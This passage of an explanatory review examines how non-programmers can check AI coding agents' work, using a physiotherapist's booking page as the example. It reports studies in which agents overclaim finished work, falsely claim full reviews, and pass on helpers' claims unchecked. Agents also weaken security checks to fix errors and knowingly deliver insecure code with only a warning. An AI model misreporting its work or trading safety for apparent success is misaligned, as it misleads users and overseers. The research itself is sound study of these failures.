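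They did not rerun the programming experiment, but found that it had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The 18-point figure is therefore doubtful. The mechanism remains plausible, because they accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. A physiotherapist who clicks "thumbs up" after booking one appointment has checked the software less thoroughly than those students checked the programs.

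### Examples to confirm or reject

A non-programmer can judge a specific case more reliably than a whole program. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik et al., 2024) presents and tests TiCoder, which relies on this. Like ClarifyGPT, TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs and compares how they behave. It then shows the user a test, consisting of an input and an expected result, whereas ClarifyGPT asks questions about the differences. The user replies that the result is right, wrong or undefined, and TiCoder discards the programs that don't match the answer. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly, so that an answer of either right or wrong eliminates many of them.

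In the earlier reminder example, three programs scheduled the reminder for a Monday 14:00 appointment for Sunday 14:00, Sunday 09:00 and Friday 09:00, respectively. The agent could ask, "Mr Evans is coming on Monday at two. His reminder goes out on Sunday at two. Is that right?" If the physiotherapist says yes, the agent keeps only the first program. If she says no, it rejects that program and uses one more example to choose between the other two. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that the approved examples stay useful because the agent can run them again after every later change.

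Fakhoury and colleagues had 15 programmers choose the correct program, if there was one, from a set of five. Each participant did one task under each condition:

| What participants did first | Share of tasks judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Confirmed or rejected two examples | 84% |
| Supplied the expected result themselves | 64% |

Only the 84% result differed significantly from the 40% result. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrongly wrote 3. Recognising a right answer was easier than producing one, but the researchers warn that people might also accept a wrong answer if the tool proposed it. One mistaken reply makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so users need a way to skip an example.

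A few examples can be enough. In simulations with short exercises, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions before TiCoder proposed an example that matched the user's intent. A whole booking page would need many more.

All the participants in the TiCoder study could program, and the examples were lines of Python. The format should suit non-programmers if the examples are about appointments, but the study didn't test this. The physiotherapist would check only the cases she sees and trust the program on all others. Like other methods that compare programs, TiCoder can't reveal a rule that every candidate program omits.

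### Scenarios and staged failures

An acceptance test can describe a whole event instead of one input. For a physiotherapist's booking page, a test might read, "Mrs Shah books Tuesday at ten. At nine that morning she tries to cancel, and sees a message asking her to ring the clinic." The physiotherapist can correct this before the agent builds anything, then act it out on the finished page or watch the agent do so in a browser.

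If the agent only reports that the scenario passed, she has to trust that the test code does what the sentence describes. One professional in Chou and colleagues' videos doubted perfect test results because the AI had probably written the tests to pass. The agent can give better evidence by switching off the cancellation rule in a copy of the page and running the scenario again. If the test now fails, she knows it can detect when the rule is missing.

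Scenarios drawn from a non-programmer's working day will still miss failures she has never imagined. Experienced developers have a better idea of where to look. Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers at work for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). Three working outside their field did not necessarily review the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour sceptically. A non-programmer can do some of this if the agent suggests what to try.

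| What the physiotherapist does | What a pass shows | What she still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Types a past date instead of choosing one from the calendar | The form refuses that date even when typed | Other dates and other forms |
| Turns off her phone's connection just after pressing "book", reconnects and presses again | That interruption produces only one appointment | Interruptions at other moments |
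| Opens one slot on two phones, books it on the first, then tries the second | The page refuses a slot that someone has already taken | Two people pressing at the same moment |
| Watches the agent send two bookings for one slot together | Only one patient gets the slot in that test | That the live page runs the same code |

A page with the race condition can still pass the two-phone test, because the first appointment is already in the diary when the second phone tries to book. To expose the fault reliably, the agent can make a test copy of the page that pauses for five seconds between checking and saving, then send both bookings during the pause. It should run this test first without the database rule, so that the physiotherapist sees two confirmations, and then with the rule, so that she sees one refusal.

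Acting out every possible failure would take days, so the agent should run most of these tests itself and invite her to watch the few that cover the failures most harmful to patients or the practice.

### A map of the project

A diagram could help a user follow what changes as the software grows. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built one in *Vibe-GUIDE* that shows a project as a few parts with plain-language names, joined by arrows with labels such as "feeds into". Parts blink while the agent works on them and stay highlighted afterwards. If the physiotherapist asked for a change to the reminders and saw the patient records highlighted too, she could ask why.

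The study compared eight programmers who had the map with eight who had only the chat. All of them completed three coding tasks, each building on the last. The two groups' median scores on the main test of understanding were nearly the same (6.0 out of 16 with the map, 5.5 without). Map users did better on how the parts relate but worse on where particular code was. They took a median of 0.4 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, compared with 4.5 minutes longer for the chat-only group.

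Map users trusted the agent slightly less, which may be good, but all eight admitted accepting some changes without properly checking them. The groups were so small that most of the differences are uncertain. A non-programmer might gain more from the map because she has no other view of the structure, or she might not understand it. Even if she does, she can verify only which parts the diagram marks as changed. A language model draws the map from the code, so she has to trust both the map and the code behind each label.

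### What the agent reports when it finishes

Most users will rely on the agent's closing message, which is often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real development sessions against the records of the work. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Among 339 claims in the study that agents withdrew or corrected after a user's challenge, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

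The false claims often accompanied real work. One agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it with a stand-in for the services it would connect to, and told the user that it should start normally. The plugin froze on the next try. The physiotherapist could receive a similar report about reminders that passed every test with an imitation text-message service but never reached a phone.

According to the summary that came with the Romanian teacher's application, it followed "all the specified requirements and business rules". Mancas and Mancas found that it accepted typed dates that broke those rules, and that its on-screen list of people who owed money showed everyone who had joined a trip. A correct explanation of a rule also doesn't prove that the code follows it. In the SWE-Clar tests, agents sometimes explained a requirement correctly but delivered code that failed it.

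In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents admit to unfinished work. They asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap, even though the instructions asked how it had chosen what to cover. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

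The researchers designed these tasks to be demanding, so the rates will not apply to every small job. They suggested that training may reward the appearance of completion, much as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but did not test this. OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims in an earlier model by rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

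A useful report for the physiotherapist would separate what the agent tested from what it didn't, and identify anything that only looks finished:

| Part of the report | Example for the booking page |
|---|---|
| Tested | I sent two bookings for the same slot at once, twenty times. One patient got the slot each time and the other saw a refusal. |
| Not tested | I haven't tried the page on an iPhone, or over the weekend when the clocks change. |
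| Placeholder | Text messages are not connected yet. The page lists the reminders it would send, but patients receive nothing. |
| For you to check | Once messages are connected, press "Send me a test reminder" and see whether it reaches your phone. |

The harness, not the model, should fill in the first row from its record of the tests that ran, because the model's own account needs checking. The page should also mark placeholders, because she may forget the report by the time she shares the link. She can verify the last row herself, but for the other rows she depends on someone comparing the report with the records.

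### Review by a second agent

A second agent can make that comparison. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and checks each claim in a report against the record of the work. It is guided by a list of common kinds of misstatement. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. When the same model was given only a one-line request to look for such claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were false or unsupported. In one case, FaithDetector flagged a claim that a list had "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button.

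Checking a report for accuracy covers less than checking the software. If the first agent never mentions simultaneous bookings, FaithDetector has no claim about them to check. A reviewer of the booking page should therefore also work from the physiotherapist's request and try to make the running page fail.

Adding agents does not by itself make the final report more honest. Smyth and colleagues required some agents to delegate parts of their review to helper agents. With helpers, the agents opened every file at least in part in a larger share of runs, but when reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also note that Anthropic acknowledges its Opus 5 model can pass on helpers' claims without verifying them. The user should therefore receive the reviewer's findings without the builder summarising them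 first.

If the reviewer reports a fault with steps to reproduce it, the physiotherapist can follow them and see the fault for herself. She cannot check a report of no faults this way, and a careless reviewer would write the same report. The harness could test the reviewer by planting a known fault in a copy of the page, such as removing the rule against double bookings. If the reviewer misses it, its approval of the real page is weak evidence that the page works.

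## How security holes enter software its owner cannot read

When the booking page loses an appointment, a patient eventually complains. But a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone read, change or do what they should not be able to, may cause no visible problems because it doesn't affect anyone who uses the page as intended. The physiotherapist could take bookings for months on a page that would give its whole patient list to any stranger who sent the right request.

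In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on how such flaws arise. They audited applications that people had put online, worked out how each flaw got in, and had an agent redo some of the work to see whether the flaws came back.

### An audit of 200 live applications

Coding agents leave traces in the projects they work on. Claude Code uses its own configuration folder, for example, and Lovable, a platform that builds websites from a description, puts its name in a page's hidden information. Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, and found 74,800 projects with such traces. They removed tutorials, projects with little documentation, and very small or very large ones, which left 38,078. From these, they kept only projects in which an AI had made the first recorded change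 and at least 90% of all recorded changes, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code.

That left 9,041 applications. The median one had about 8,000 lines of code and took just over eight days from first change to last. Nearly all (96%) were web applications, and 984 of those were live. The researchers picked 200 of the live ones at random.

Two AI auditors, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, examined each application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time, and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that an AI had not introduced left 2,125. Another agent then checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried to build a harmless probe of the live site. It sent 1,287 cases to two of the researchers, who reviewed each one independently and agreed that 1,186 were exploitable.

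Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one of these flaws, and the median among those 182 was six. The researchers rated 65.77% of the flaws Critical or High, the top two of four severity levels. Applications of up to 5,000 lines had about two flaws each and those above 20,000 lines had about twelve, but the smaller ones had nearly four times as many per line. Even a small application, such as a one-page booking site, can therefore be unsafe.

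The 91% is evidence of how often software built this way goes online with serious flaws, but every project was open source, and a clinic owner who never publishes her code may differ from people who do. Some of the projects' owners were probably programmers who chose to let the agent do nearly everything. The figure does not show that AI writes less secure software than people do, because Deng and colleagues did not audit human-written applications in the same way.

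Three checks make relying on AI auditors less of a concern. The human review removed false alarms, and two outside security researchers who examined 20 of the projects found nothing the auditors had missed. The auditors also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice website.

### What the flaws let strangers do

Three kinds of flaw made up 60% of the total. The most common was broken access control, which accounted for 29% of the flaws and appeared at least once in 64% of the applications. Software with this flaw fails to check whether a person is allowed to do what they are asking. Suppose the booking page shows the "delete appointment" button only to the physiotherapist, but the server deletes an appointment for anyone who sends the request. The page looks right to everyone, but a patient who knows how to send the request without the button can delete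 all her appointments. About three quarters of the access-control flaws were in code that runs on the server, which users never see.

Injection, in which software treats typed text as instructions, accounted for 17% of the flaws and affected 54% of the applications. For example, a malicious visitor could type a short program into the "reason for visit" box. If the page doesn't neutralise it, the program runs in the physiotherapist's browser when she opens the appointment, and can do whatever she can do while logged in.

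Authentication failures (15% of flaws, 51.5% of applications) occur when software doesn't properly check who somebody is. A page might accept any password, or keep a login valid long after it should have expired. Such a page lets the physiotherapist in every time she tries, so she has no reason to suspect it.

### Eight ways the flaws got in

For each flaw, two researchers separately read the code, any comments in it and its history, then described how the flaw arose. They combined their descriptions into eight failure modes.

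| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code lacks a necessary protection that the request didn't mention | 658 | 55.5% |
| Demo-oriented design | The agent builds something that is only good enough for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
| Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers only some of the code that needs it | 110 | 9.3% |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent fixes a visible error by weakening a protection | 100 | 8.4% |
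| User-dependent security | The agent silently leaves a necessary step to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
| Forgotten obligations | The agent postpones a protection and never adds it | 50 | 4.2% |
| Hallucination | Security code relies on something that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% |
| Insecure instructions | The instructions themselves call for something unsafe | 9 | 0.8% |

**Hidden security rules** are implicit requirements that the user is unlikely to think of. In one application, the code wrote a response from an outside service into the page without "escaping" it, the step that makes a browser display text instead of running it. Other hidden rules include scrambling passwords before storing them and running security checks on the server instead of in the visitor's browser.

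These rules hold for almost any website, so the agent can apply them without asking. It still has to ask the physiotherapist about access rules that depend on how the clinic works.

The 55.5% is probably less exact than it looks. Deng and colleagues worked from the projects rather than the users' conversations with their agents, so they had to infer what a request had left out. When a protection was postponed, the code often contains a note about it, and a comment may identify a shortcut taken for a demonstration. A flaw without such a clue would tend to end up in this group, whatever its cause.

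**Demo-oriented design** produced more serious flaws on average, with 79% rated Critical or High. One application had tokens that gave it access to users' accounts on another service. It stored them in the browser as base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse in a second. The code had a comment noting that this was for a demo, but the function that converted the tokens was named "encrypt". A non-programmer who asked whether the tokens were encrypted might well have been told yes.

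Such shortcuts are harmless in a rough version with invented patients. If the physiotherapist likes that version and wants to start using it, the agent has to find and replace every shortcut before a real patient books.

**Function-fix side effects** are flaws that users can unknowingly encourage. One agent got around an error with an application's login service by adding a second way to log in, with a username and password written into the code. Anyone who read the code could then get in. Suppose a slightly wrong access rule on the booking page stops the physiotherapist from opening her own patient list, and she pastes in the error message and asks the agent to fix it. Deleting the rule would immediately give her the result she wanted. The coder described earlier, who sent 31 error messages in a row, gave the agent many opportunities to make this kind of fix.

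**User-dependent security** problems arise when the agent and the user each leave a precaution to the other. One agent set up backups that copied an application's database into ordinary files in the project folder. It assumed the user would exclude them when publishing the code, as an experienced developer would. The user published everything, including people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. A non-programmer can't be expected to take a precaution she has never heard of, so the agent should either take it for her or store the backups somewhere else.

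One of the other four modes is incomplete change propagation. In one case, an agent added a key check to a new group of functions but left eleven older ones open. Another mode is the forgotten obligation. One application let people log in with just an email address, and its code contained a reminder to add password checking later, followed by "For now, just log them in." Researchers rated 90% of forgotten obligations Critical or High severity.

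In the hallucination example, the code called an encryption function that does not exist. The surrounding code was written to continue after errors, so the application kept running without effective encryption. In the insecure instructions example, a project's guide told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, and the agent did so. There may have been more than nine cases of such instructions, because the researchers could identify them only if they survived somewhere in the project.

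### The Lovable database flaw

A well-known case of security left to the user involves Lovable itself. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), an entry in NVD, the US government's register of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in sites that Lovable generated up to 15 April 2025. An insufficient "row-level security" policy let attackers read or change data in the sites' databases without logging in.

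Many Lovable sites store their data with a company called Supabase, and a visitor's browser communicates with the database directly. The database therefore must restrict which rows each visitor can read. On the booking page, a suitable rule would let patients read only the rows with their own patient number. Without such a rule, a stranger can bypass the page and request the whole table.

*The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that two employees of Replit, a competitor of Lovable, scanned 1,645 applications featured on Lovable's site. They found this problem in 170 of them, about 10%, which exposed information about their users to anyone. The exposed data included names, email addresses, financial details and secret keys for paid AI services. The 10% is far below the 91% in the later audit because the scan looked for one kind of exposure, while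 the audit looked for any exploitable flaw.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the CVE record, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, but most customers could not have written the missing rules or noticed that they were missing. Lovable had told users that what they built was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", although it acknowledged that a badly configured database could expose data and suggested a human security review for sensitive information.

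According to the Replit report, the security scan that Lovable then introduced checked only whether the database's access controls were switched on, so it would have passed a rule that let every logged-in patient read every record. Lovable's newer scan runs for 10 to 15 seconds before publication, looks for missing rules and gaps in authorisation, and repairs some of them automatically. Lovable can also block publication over critical problems. This setting is on by default for new Enterprise workspaces, which a one-person clinic is unlikely to have. Even a good scan can't tell from the code alone whether the physiotherapist wants her receptionist to see treatment notes.

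### Replaying 70 flaws

To find out what makes these flaws more or less likely, Deng and colleagues chose 70 of them from seven of the eight failure modes, leaving out hallucination because it is hard to reproduce. For each flaw, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature, without mentioning the security problem. They then checked by hand whether the same flaw or a similar one had returned.

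The baseline configuration gave GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models, a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. Each of the other seven configurations changed one thing from the baseline. With three attempts per configuration, there were 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs.

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for code that is "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
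| Add a security-hardening skill to the harness | 25 | 11.9% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| None (baseline) | 54 | 25.7% |
| Use the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
| Use the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
| Give detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

A skill here is a set of reusable instructions the agent can draw on. The skill in the experiment and the request for production-ready code each cut the rate by more than half. Asking for well-structured code or a review made a difference small enough to be chance. The middle model did much better than the weak one, but the strongest did no better than the middle one.

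The physiotherapist would write something like the baseline request. She wouldn't add "ready for production", because she assumes that a page for patients has to be fit for them to use, so the harness should add it for her. Her request already mentions patients, which is enough for the agent to treat the job as one for real use, and she loses nothing if it does. Under the production-ready request, the rate for hidden security rules fell from 24.2% to 6.1%, so the model evidently could supply most of these protections when prompted.

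Detailed technical instructions had the opposite effect. Judging from the records of the runs, the researchers thought the agent followed such instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. Or the instructions, which were based on a project that had gone wrong, may have steered the agent back towards that project's design. Either way, a non-programmer who has a chatbot turn her idea into an impressive technical brief, or copies one from a forum, may end up with a less secure application. Deng and colleagues advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand, but nothing in the experiment suggests that she should hold back details about the clinic.

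The 25.7% is how often one particular flaw came back in tasks that the researchers had chosen because an agent had already failed at them once, so it is not the chance that a new application will have a flaw. A run that avoided that flaw but introduced another would not count. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and configuration, three identical attempts did not all have the same outcome.

Results for single failure modes are even less reliable. Insecure instructions and user-dependent security had only four flaws each, or twelve runs per configuration. The production-ready request seemed to make insecure instructions more dangerous, but the difference was only two runs, from one in twelve to three in twelve. The security skill did not change the figure for forgotten obligations, which stayed at 6 of 21 runs. This is a hint that general security advice doesn't get an agent to finish what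 it postponed.

### A harder test of the same reminder

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) gives a bleaker picture of current agents. It used 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one at three scales: a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project. In each of the resulting 450 tasks, an agent had to rewrite the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether it withstood attacks.

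The six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The agent that did best on security, which ran Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attacks in only 25.1%. The tasks were meant to be difficult, and the researchers favoured vulnerabilities with large, complicated fixes, so agents should do better on an ordinary booking page. The agents also could not ask a user questions.

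Wu and colleagues repeated the test on four models, adding one sentence to ask for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained about 16 points each, with almost no loss of working code. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one point. These results support the finding that a brief reminder can help a lot, but most of the code was still insecure or broken.

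Agents' success rates varied widely by type of flaw. Without the reminder, agents succeeded in 34.3% of attempts at tasks about memory safety, where the code must not read or write outside the memory it has reserved, and 18.3% of attempts at tasks about access control. For information exposure, where software reveals data it should have withheld, they succeeded in 0.7%, or one of 144 attempts. With the reminder, the success rate for information exposure was still among the lowest.

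Wu and colleagues attribute this to what each protection requires. A careful programmer checks the limits of a list as part of writing good code. But deciding which data a page should withhold requires thinking about who will use the page and who might abuse it, and the descriptions did not include this information. If the physiotherapist says "make it secure," the agent may therefore store passwords safely but still leave diagnoses visible to the wrong people.

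### Recognising a flaw and delivering it anyway

Deng and colleagues read the records of the 434 runs in the replay experiment in which the flaw returned. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning, a recommendation or a code comment instead of a fix, though a comment doesn't help a user who will never open the file.

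In the other 344 runs the agent didn't mention the risk, but the model may still have known about it. In *SoK*, a review of research on secure code generation, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models' knowledge of security separately from the code they write. The models scored far above chance on 6,382 questions about established rules for secure programming, and those that knew more also tended to write better code. But they did much worse at writing secure code than at answering the questions, a difference the researchers call a "knowledge–actuation gap".

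In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) observed the same gap within single conversations. They had agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects, at places where a mistake could cause a memory error. When an agent had written a vulnerability, they asked it whether its code contained any bugs. Three agents, running GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average.

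Timing may explain why this result differs from the replay experiment, where asking the agent to review its changes hardly helped. Deng and colleagues included that instruction in the original request, while Sun and colleagues asked directly about bugs after the work was finished. Memory errors are also the type of flaw that agents handled best in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, so the 69.9% may be too high for flaws in rules about who can read a patient's record. A separate review at the end still seems better, but neither study compared the two approaches on the same tasks.

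When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to explain their code, 76.5% of the explanations were that the code followed similar code elsewhere in the project, which had a similar vulnerability. Models' explanations of their choices are not always reliable, but an experiment supports this one. The researchers gave agents the same task in two versions of a project, one with secure code in comparable places and one with insecure code. The share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%.

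The effect was much smaller in web applications, where insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours. But the agent had no need to read those neighbours, which were separate programs, whereas a new feature on the booking page would depend on the existing code. If the appointments page doesn't check who is asking, an agent that adds a waiting list six months later may copy the omission, leaving both the physiotherapist's appointments and the waiting list unprotected.

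A general intention to write secure code doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the agent had more often planned and tested for the specific threat in the secure ones. In some of the insecure ones, it had tried to make the code secure in a general way but missed the flaw. On the booking page, a plan to "follow security best practices" would be weaker than a plan to stop one patient from reading another's record, with a test that tries to read another patient's record.

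Agents seldom tell users about these flaws. Sun and colleagues also checked agents' final messages after working on the vulnerable code. Claude Opus 5.5 raised a concern about the flaw in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

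## When to fix, warn or refuse over a risk

Suppose the agent tests the booking page just before launch and finds that one patient can read another's records. When Deng and colleagues replayed known flaws, agents sometimes recognised a risk like this and delivered the code anyway, with only a warning or a comment. A warning is often the weakest option when the user can't read code.

### Six possible responses

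| Response | When it suits | Example from the booking page |
|---|---|---|
| Fix it silently | There is one right repair, and the owner would notice no difference | Scrambling passwords before storing them |
| Fix it and say so | The repair changes what people see or do, or the fault may already have done harm | Logging patients out after twenty idle minutes |
| Ask | The right repair depends on how the clinic works | Whether the receptionist may see treatment notes |
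| Warn and continue | The risk is modest and falls on the owner, who can act on it | The free text-message plan stops after 100 reminders a month |
| Hold back deployment | Other people could suffer serious harm, and the agent hasn't yet removed the cause | One patient can read another's records |
| Refuse | The request is itself to harm or deceive people | Passing patients' diagnoses to an advertiser without telling them |

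The more severe a harm is and the harder it is to reverse, the less preventing it should depend on the owner reading a message. If patients would bear the harm, her agreement isn't enough, because the risk isn't only hers to accept. If she can't understand or act on the information, giving it to her mostly shifts the blame to her.

The agent should try to repair a flaw before it considers a warning, but repairs can break working software. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, a 2025 benchmark of coding agents, found that agents given extra guidance about security risks wrote working code less often. The problem may be shrinking, since newer agents wrote working code almost as often when Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence security reminder. The agent should still rerun its tests after a security repair and tell the owner about any change she might notice.

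A silent repair is also wrong if the page is already live. If patients' records were exposed for a month, a fix protects them from now on, but the owner needs to know that someone may have already copied them. She may have to tell her patients or a regulator.

### Three findings on the booking page

| | Readable patient records | No backup | Slow search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High | High if the data disappears | Low |
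| Reversible? | No, because nobody can recall a copied record | Not after a loss, but easy to prevent | Yes |
| Who bears the harm | Patients | Mainly the clinic | The owner |
| Can she judge it and act? | She understands the harm but can't make the repair | Yes, once the agent explains it | Yes, she sees it herself |
| Response | Fix and say so; hold back deployment until a test passes | Fix and say so; ask if it costs money | Fix if cheap, otherwise leave it |

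For the patient records, the agent should add the missing access rule, then log in as one invented patient and try to open another's record. The page should stay private until that attempt fails.

Whether to insist on a backup is harder to decide. A single wrong command can erase a database, and the physiotherapist may assume that anything online has a spare copy. The agent should set up daily copies, protect them as carefully as the originals, and restore one to a test page to check that it works. If this costs money, she can decide whether to pay, because she knows what losing her appointments would mean. If she declines, the agent could launch the page anyway and email her each day's list. Refusing to launch would hold the page to a stricter standard than the paper diary it replaces, since paper diaries usually have no backup either.

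The slow search doesn't need a warning. She will notice it herself, and a warning would use up attention she needs for more serious problems.

### Why warnings alone are weak

Researchers have studied browser and phone warnings far more than warnings from coding agents. One of their main findings is habituation, which means that people respond less to a warning the more often they see it.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had 102 students download and rate three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app with one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had quizzed them on the list. Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the dangerous apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among students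 whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rate fell only to 76%.

These students knew exactly which permissions to refuse, but many still stopped refusing them. The physiotherapist would start out knowing less. An agent could vary how its warnings look, but sending fewer seems better, especially since the students responded more strongly again after a day's rest.

Better wording may not help much by itself. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, redesigned the message that Google's Chrome browser displays when a connection may not be private. In a 2014 experiment with users of pre-release versions, they changed the text and the layout separately:

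| Version of the warning | Share of warnings after which users stayed away |
|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 30.9% |
| New text, old layout | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout | 58.3% |

The new layout had a bright blue button for the safe choice and hid the link to proceed behind the word "Advanced". After Google released it to everyone, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% months later.

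Understanding the danger doesn't explain why people made the safer choice. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. They offered two answers, so guessing would have given 50%. Of those who saw the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, compared with 37.7% for the old text. A layout that works even when the user doesn't understand the danger is useful for a non-programmer, but it would steer her just as effectively towards a bad recommendation.

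Some warnings work well. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt observed more than 25 million browser warnings in ordinary use. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's. But a browser warning interrupts people and makes them choose before the page loads, which a sentence near the end of an agent's report does not do. A harness could copy the browsers by making "Keep private while the agent fixes this" the prominent button and putting "Publish anyway" on a second screen.

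According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the usual approval prompt from a coding agent is a raw command on a single line, which technical users can judge but non-technical users typically can't. Some tools also explain the risk, and others ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of every step.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted without the user approving each action, sometimes because users had turned off approval prompts, which could number in the hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear how the action would affect the files. A prompt may show only a short command that runs a script, and that script can do almost anything.

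An agent also shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a sign of growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. It recommends that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone. The physiotherapist would find "This will permanently delete 212 appointments" much more useful than the database command itself.

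### Misplaced confidence

A user who sees no warning may assume the software is safe. An early experiment found misplaced confidence even among people who could read the code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned participants to write code with or without an assistant based on an early OpenAI model. The final sample, mostly students, had 33 people with the assistant and 14 without. They had up to two hours for tasks such as encrypting a message and adding a name to a database.

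On four of the five tasks analysed, the group with the assistant wrote less secure code. In the database task, 36% of this group left their code open to injection, compared with 7% of the others. Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the others rated theirs. Assistant users who wrote insecure code also trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code. On a task about restricting access to files, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers.

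The study was small. When the researchers pooled the tasks and controlled for experience and security training, the difference in security fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056). The model is also long obsolete, so the experiment is poor evidence about how secure today's agents are. Still, 87% of the secure answers involved substantial edits to what the assistant had written, and a non-programmer can't make such edits.

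A newer study suggests that the overconfidence doesn't depend on having an assistant. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security tasks both with and without GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure solution, and many didn't realise their final code was insecure, although they knew the researchers would assess its security. If professionals misjudge code they have just worked on, the physiotherapist's willingness to publish doesn't show that she has weighed the risk.

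### A warning the owner can use

Warnings are still necessary when the agent can't resolve a risk alone. Felt and colleagues drew on earlier research that favours short, plain and specific text with a clear instruction. People are more likely to follow "open a window" than "use in a well-ventilated room". Felt and colleagues' own warnings still had low comprehension scores, which shows that this advice doesn't guarantee understanding and that being brief can conflict with being specific. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a new Firefox message with a section headed "What can you do about it?"

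A risk score cannot replace this information. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) used comic strips to explore how people might react to an AI's estimate of how easily a stranger could identify them from a post. The estimates alone were not enough to motivate people to reduce the risk effectively. The study recommends explaining how the system reached an estimate and suggesting changes that keep what the person wanted to say. On the booking page, the agent could suggest removing the "reason for visit" box, which would keep online booking but leave less data to expose.

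Here is a warning that would be of little use to the physiotherapist:

> Warning: row-level security is not enabled on the appointments table. This may expose sensitive data. Review your access policies before going to production. Continue?

This version gives her something to act on:

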